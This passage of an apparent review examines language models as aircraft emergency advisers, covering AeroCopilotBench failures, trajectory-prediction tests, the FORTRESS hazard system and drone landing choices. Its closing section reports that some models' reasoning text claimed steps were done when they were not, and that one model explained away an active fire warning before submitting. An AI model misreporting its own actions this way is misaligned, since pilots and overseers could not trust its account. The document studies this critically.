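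The model works through a simulated emergency by calling tools. It can read instruments and set switches, but it cannot directly change facts such as whether the engine is on fire. The fire goes out only when the model has set the right switches. The model stops when it submits its work or reaches 48 turns.

A run succeeds only if the model meets every goal and never breaks a safety rule. For example, the model fails if it shuts down the Piper's working engine, even briefly. Some goals are critical, such as putting out the fire, while others concern the final positions of particular switches. The researchers derived 259 safety rules from the handbooks and confirmed that each task was solvable and that a program that did nothing scored zero.

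Twelve models attempted each task three times, for 2,628 runs in total. The table adds a column for the share of tasks each model would pass three times in a row if every run had the same independent chance of success.

| Model | Successful runs | Tasks with three successes | Expected if runs were independent | Runs with no safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 38.3% | 97.3% |
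| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 20.4% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 14.9% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.1% | 28.8% | 9.8% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 20.5% | 9.5% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.2% | 8.2% | 2.5% | 85.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.3% | 12.3% | 2.3% | 86.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 22.4% | 11.0% | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Nex-N2 Pro | 21.0% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 77.2% |
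| Qwen3.5 397B | 18.7% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 79.9% |

Most of the 1,604 failed runs still met every critical goal. Of these, 1,068 missed at least one other goal, and 20 met all the goals but broke a safety rule on the way. The remaining 516 missed a critical goal. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the critical goals in at least 97% of its runs.

### Why successes cluster

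GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded three times in a row on 39 of the 73 tasks. If its chance of success in every run had equalled its overall success rate of 72.6%, it would have done so on about 28 (0.726³ = 38%). Its successes were therefore concentrated in particular tasks. On the 34 tasks where it failed at least once, it succeeded in 42 of 102 runs, or 41%. A model that always succeeded on half its tasks and succeeded 45% of the time on the rest would show much the same pattern, with a success rate of about 73% and three successes in a row on about 55% of tasks.

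The clusters partly follow the type of emergency. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 35 of 36 runs with an in-flight engine failure in the Piper, and in all six with an engine fire in the Cessna. It succeeded in one of 12 runs with an engine fire in the Piper, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was less successful overall, succeeded in eight of 12. A model's overall score is therefore a poor predictor of how it will handle a particular emergency.

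If failures cluster in particular emergencies, a designer might allow the software to advise only on the emergencies it handles well. But three successes in three runs are not enough to show that it handles one well. A model that fails 63% of the time on a task has about a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need about 300 runs of one task without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

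### Steps that appear in one run and not the next

The same model can respond differently to the same emergency because software usually picks each word partly at random. The model assigns a score vᵢ to each candidate word, and the software chooses that word with probability

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, controls how strongly the choice favours the highest score. Yuan and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.2. Suppose the two best candidates score 2 and 1. The software would choose the second one 27% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only 0.7% of the time at 0.2. Over 50 such choices, however, the chance of picking the second candidate at least once is still about 29%, and one different word can change everything that follows.

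Many of the steps that a model left out of a failed run were ones it had carried out in another run of the same task. The share was 44% to 89%, depending on the model, and GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out 22 of its 25 omitted steps in another run. The models could evidently produce most of these steps, but not reliably. An ordinary electronic checklist, which keeps an unfinished item on the screen, could catch many such omissions without any learned component.

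Factual knowledge was also a poor guide to performance. Six of the models took a multiple-choice test of 1,200 aviation questions. Qwen3.5 397B scored about as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its success rate in the simulated cockpit was less than half of DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

### Reasons that sound right

Yuan and colleagues reviewed all 557 failed runs from four models whose reasoning text they could read. GPT-5.6 Sol was not among the four. The most common problem was inconsistency, which occurred in 54% of these runs. This was mainly the model omitting a step it had carried out in another run of the same kind of emergency. In 39%, the model justified an action that contradicted the handbook. A run could have both problems.

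In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to handle an electrical fire in a simulated Cessna. The handbook required the crew to turn off the standby battery along with the other power sources, but the model left it armed, citing normal operation in its reasoning text. It completed the other steps, but the fire kept burning. It then read the warning display five times, each time getting "ELECTRICAL FIRE". In its reasoning, the model treated the warning as a light that might stay on until someone reset it. It opened the air vents, restored electrical power and submitted its work with the warning still showing. Qwen3.7 Max made a similar mistake in another run, describing the active warning as "likely a latched warning from the event".

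The model had the correct information in this case, and its explanation was possible, since some aircraft warnings stay on after the fault has gone. Restoring power was reasonable if the fire was out, but it could feed a fire that was still burning. While either was possible, the safe response was to keep the power off and look for a missed step.

Some mistaken reasons recurred across models. At least three of the four models gave each of those below.

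| Emergency | What the models did | Their reason | What the handbook requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cessna electrical fire, still burning | Opened the vents | To clear the smoke | Make sure the fire is out first |
| Cessna electrical fire, now out | Left the cabin heat, standby battery or avionics off | Isolation is safer after a fire | Restore them if the flight needs electrical power |
| Cessna electrical system at too high a voltage | Left the first avionics circuit on | The crew needs navigation and radio | Turn it off at once, and keep the second circuit on in cloud |
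| Piper engine fire | Closed the cowl flap, which lets cooling air out of the engine compartment | To starve the fire of air | Open it |
| Piper propeller turning too fast | Shut the engine down | The propeller's speed control has failed | Keep the engine running, and reduce throttle and airspeed |

Each reason is plausible to someone who understands fires and engines in general but not this aircraft. Better models were not much better at avoiding such mistakes. The researchers counted every missed goal and broken safety rule in the failed runs. Errors with no stated reason fell from 526 for the least successful of the four models to 114 for the most successful, while errors with a stated reason ranged only from 117 to 164.

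GPT-5.6 Sol had the same weakness. It succeeded in 40% of runs on the 20 tasks where these mistaken reasons were common, compared with 80% on 20 other tasks that were equally hard for the weakest models. This suggests that newer general-purpose models may become more consistent without learning the exceptions that apply to a particular aircraft.

### What the test leaves out

The models in AeroCopilotBench had to recall emergency procedures from their training. They could look up weather, airports, regulations and the handbook's performance figures, but not its checklists. A cockpit adviser would normally have those checklists, so the scores may understate how well one could perform. LeRAAT did supply manuals, but it didn't measure accuracy. Researchers could repeat the 73 tasks with the relevant handbook pages in the prompt. If the models then stopped giving mistaken reasons, missing information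 was probably the cause.

The scoring is strict enough that a run can fail because the model left the cabin heat off after a fire, a much less serious mistake than restoring power while the fire is burning. There are no results for human pilots on the same tasks, so the test doesn't show whether a pilot working from memory would score above or below 72.6%.

In other ways the test is easier than a real emergency. The simulated cockpit changes only when the model sets a switch, so a fire does not spread while the model works. Another pilot handles the flying, and the instruments are always correct. AI companies have released newer models since these tests, and those models could score higher.

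The test's most important limit for judging how models handle unfamiliar situations is that every emergency came from a published handbook, which may have been in the models' training text. A high score would show that a model can carry out a known procedure, but would give little evidence of what it would do without one. The test measured two of the four properties of reliable reasoning, correct action and consistency, but not calibrated confidence or the ability to identify what is unknown.

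Researchers could adapt the simulated cockpit to test models in novel situations. For example, they could combine an electrical fire with flight in cloud, where turning off the power also disables instruments that the pilot needs. A panel of experienced pilots would have to agree on the acceptable actions beforehand. The researchers could also invent an aircraft with unusual systems, so that no model's training data could have included it.

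### Predicting what the aircraft will do next

An adviser may also need to predict the aircraft's future position and speed. *PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on this task, using 708 segments of real flights by two types of light aircraft. Each model received recent flight data and was asked to predict the aircraft's next position, speed and attitude.

A specialised forecasting network had an average error of 7.0, compared with 11.3 to 13.6 for GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, depending on the wording of their prompts. These averages combine errors in different units, such as feet, knots and degrees, so they are useful only for comparing models. In climbs and approaches, when height, speed and configuration change together, the language models' errors rose above 13, while the forecasting network's stayed below 8.

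Those language models are now old. In *FLY-EVAL++*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used the same flight data to screen 66 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5. Only 21 reliably gave complete answers in the required format. The researchers scored those 21 on several measures, including a safety score based on errors in airspeed, altitude and vertical speed. An airspeed error below half a knot gets full marks, and one of five knots or more gets none.

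Models with similar accuracy had very different safety scores. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 92% for accuracy, but 64.5% and 92.7% for safety. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the accuracy score divides each error by the full range of that quantity. If airspeeds range over 150 knots, a five-knot error lowers the accuracy score for airspeed by about 3% but reduces the safety score for it to zero. However, five knots can matter a great deal on an approach close to the stalling speed.

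The best models also did worse at predicting three steps ahead. GPT-5's safety score was 92.1% for one step and 73.3% for three, and none of the 21 models scored above 76% on the longer task. The test used routine flights, and Wu and colleagues explicitly exclude emergencies. A language model that advises on whether an aircraft can reach a runway should therefore get the answer from a conventional performance calculation, as a pilot would, rather than estimate it from text.

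### Foreseeing hazards before an alarm

Each task in AeroCopilotBench has one right procedure. For a hazard that nobody listed, a system has to recognise the danger and then find a safe response. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) describe FORTRESS, a system they built for such hazards and tested on drones and a walking robot. It uses large models for the slow reasoning before anything goes wrong, and faster software for the urgent work.

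During normal operation, FORTRESS prepares in three ways. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, finds possible refuges that fit a general description such as "empty, flat roofs". Another model lists types of danger in the area, such as high temperature or injury to a worker. An embedding model then converts each type of danger, and many descriptions of known safe scenes, into lists of numbers.

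The distance between a scene e and a danger φ is

d(e, φ) = 1 − (e · φ) ÷ (‖e‖ ‖φ‖)

The distance between two descriptions is small when their meanings are similar. For each danger, the software sets a threshold so that only a small share α of safe scenes fall below it. It treats a new scene as hazardous if its distance from the danger is below the threshold. Suppose, using invented distances, that the threshold for "worker injury" is 0.60. A ladder at 0.72 and a person at 0.70 would both pass, but a person on a ladder at 0.55 would be flagged as hazardous. The walking robot's software did make this distinction, although its examples of safe scenes included no such accident.

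When a monitor raises an alarm, FORTRESS plans a path to a refuge that avoids the hazardous areas. If it finds no safe path, it tries another refuge, and it can record which hazard ruled out each option. Finding the refuges took 5.8 seconds on average, and listing the dangers took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. After the alarm, checking a scene took about 0.01 seconds and planning a path took 1.3 seconds. In simulated flights over a city, FORTRESS produced successful safe plans more than 90% of the time. A real drone flying among model buildings avoided roofs with a fire, construction work and parked vehicles, and landed on a roof garden.

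The table compares FORTRESS with directly asking a large model whether each scene is safe. The figures are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe scenes rejected and the share of safe scenes accepted. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Boat | Road vehicle | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
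| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Asking o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Asking o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Asking GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Ganai and colleagues emphasise that FORTRESS reached about 0.9 or better in all three settings, but each setting required a different embedding model. A designer has to choose one before the system meets the hazard. With any single embedding model, FORTRESS did worse than o3-mini in at least one setting, although it is more than 50 times faster than querying o3-mini or o4-mini. With the walking robot, the best version of FORTRESS missed 18% of the unsafe scenes, while o4-mini missed none but rejected 30% of the safe ones.

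Listing more dangers can also produce more false alarms. If a list has ten dangers and the threshold for each wrongly flags 5% of safe scenes, up to half of all safe scenes could be flagged at least once. Longer lists generally improved detection in the study's data, but a designer would still need stricter thresholds for longer lists to limit false alarms.

FORTRESS also relies on people to write the general descriptions of possible refuges, and it assumes that a separate monitor will detect the need for one. A drone can hover while the software looks for another roof, but an airliner on approach at 140 knots travels about 300 feet in the 1.3 seconds that planning takes. The airliner also needs a runway, so it has far fewer refuges to choose from.

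### Choosing a landing site from camera images

Ortiz and colleagues gave a vision-language model a more direct role in choosing where a drone should land after an alarm. Conventional software and a small depth-estimation network find flat surfaces below the drone. The model ranks images of up to five of these surfaces, the drone flies to the top-ranked one, and the model checks it again before the drone descends. The researchers kept the model away from the flight controls because it might report objects that aren't there, give inconsistent answers or respond too slowly.

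In two prepared scenes, each with one clear roof and one cluttered roof, GPT-5 chose correctly in all 20 trials of each scene. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, chose correctly in 20% of trials in the first scene. In the second, it wrongly rejected the clear roof in 80% of its final checks, often because of the tile texture.

The researchers then had GPT-5 land the drone from 20 starting points across a simulated city. It landed safely 15 times, or 75%, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Of the other five landings, two were on roofs crowded with ventilation equipment and two were on highways. In the fifth, the model kept rejecting sites until the system reached its limit of ten rounds and forced a landing. In the final round, it had rejected a clear roof after apparently mistaking pipes for two birds.

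The drop from 100% to 75% suggests that the choice is much harder when there is no obvious answer. In one run, the model repeatedly selected a highway because it looked flat and empty, but traffic returned while the drone was on its way. The model's text mentioned the risk of oncoming vehicles, but its ranking gave that risk too little weight. The prompt also required the model to choose a site, so it could not reject every option.

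GPT-5 took an average of 25.8 seconds to respond. The fastest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, took 3.8 seconds, and InternVL 2.5, running on a local computer, took 8.6. Safe landings took 2.2 rounds on average, and each round normally includes two queries, so GPT-5 would spend nearly two minutes responding, excluding flight time between sites. US Airways Flight 1549 landed on the Hudson about three and a half minutes after it hit the birds. A slow model might still help with a fuel leak during cruise, but it would have to prepare its advice in advance, as FORTRESS does, to be useful in a sudden emergency near the ground.

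### The argument from broad knowledge

Supporters of language models in the cockpit argue that nobody can list every emergency in advance, and that a language model can apply its broad knowledge of how the world works to an unlisted one, while a network trained for one narrow task cannot. If they are right, a language model should be the better aid when an aircraft encounters something new.

No list of emergencies can be complete, but a simple rule can handle some unlisted ones without fresh reasoning. Automatic ground-collision avoidance, for example, works whether the pilot has fainted, become distracted or misread an instrument, because the same pull-up is right in each case. A language model would be most useful where the right action depends on details that such a rule ignores.

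The experiments also give reasonable evidence that language models have broad knowledge. FORTRESS could flag a person on a ladder without any example of that accident, and GPT-5 usually preferred an empty roof to a cluttered one. These hazards were new to the robots, but fires, ladders and traffic appear constantly in the models' training text and images. A new interaction between two aircraft systems might not appear there at all, and none of these experiments tested one.

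Language models are weakest at turning general knowledge into the right action for a particular aircraft. In AeroCopilotBench, general knowledge sometimes caused the mistake. Starving a fire of air is sensible in a kitchen, but the same idea led models to close a flap that the Piper's handbook requires the crew to open. The researchers could detect the error because they had the handbook. In an emergency that no handbook covers, the model would still lack the details of the aircraft, and there would be no written procedure to check its answer against.

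Supporters can reply that human pilots also use general knowledge when no procedure applies, and that a model with full access to the aircraft's technical manuals might reason correctly from the design of the aircraft's systems. This is possible, and newer models may be better at it. An experiment to test this would have to give the model those manuals and present it with an emergency they do not describe.

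Comparing language models with narrow networks sets a low standard, because a runway detector cannot suggest a diversion and almost any relevant suggestion would be an improvement. A more demanding comparison is with a trained crew using its existing checklists, whose decisions the model would need to improve. LeRAAT came closest to testing this, with three pilots.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

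Language models are appealing partly because they can explain their advice in ordinary words. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what produced the advice. A model can generate a convincing explanation that is not faithful, just as a heat map can outline a runway without showing what the network relied on.

The AeroCopilotBench records give some reason to doubt that a model's text is a reliable account of its actions. In some runs, the text claimed that the model had completed a step when it had not. About 990 of the 1,580 errors in the reviewed runs had no visible reason, so an investigator with only the text would not know why they happened. In the other cases, the reason matched the action, but that does not show that the reason caused it.

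Ortiz and colleagues also studied the drone model's explanations by grouping its answers by wording. The three groups roughly matched whether the model had similar surfaces to choose from, different ones, or only one. They saw this as an encouraging sign that the model adapts its reasoning to the situation. The wording did change with the options, but a model could change its wording without changing how it chooses.

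Engineers can test a stated reason by removing the fact it depends on. Suppose a model leaves the Cessna's first avionics circuit on because the crew needs its radio. The engineers could repeat the task with a prompt in which the crew has a working hand-held radio and navigation unit. Let q₁ be the share of runs in which the model leaves the circuit on in the original task, and q₀ the share in the changed one. The effect of the reason is

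q₁ − q₀

If the model leaves the circuit on in 16 of 20 original runs and 4 of 20 changed ones, the effect is 60 percentage points, and the need for a radio probably influenced the action. If it leaves the circuit on in 15 of the changed runs instead, something else probably influenced the action. Engineers could also add a fact that should not matter, such as a remark from the captain that he likes the vents open, and check whether it changes the model's actions without appearing in its explanations. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Ortiz and colleagues report such a test.

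A pilot has no time for these experiments, and a fluent reason may make bad advice easier to accept. Requiring each recommendation to cite the instrument reading and handbook passage that support it would be more practical. Conventional software could then confirm that the reading is current and the passage is genuine. It could also enforce simple rules, such as keeping the power off while a fire warning is active, which would have stopped DeepSeek V4 Pro from restoring it. These checks do not depend on whether the model's explanation is faithful. In an emergency that no handbook covers, the software could still confirm the readings but would have no passage to check the action against.
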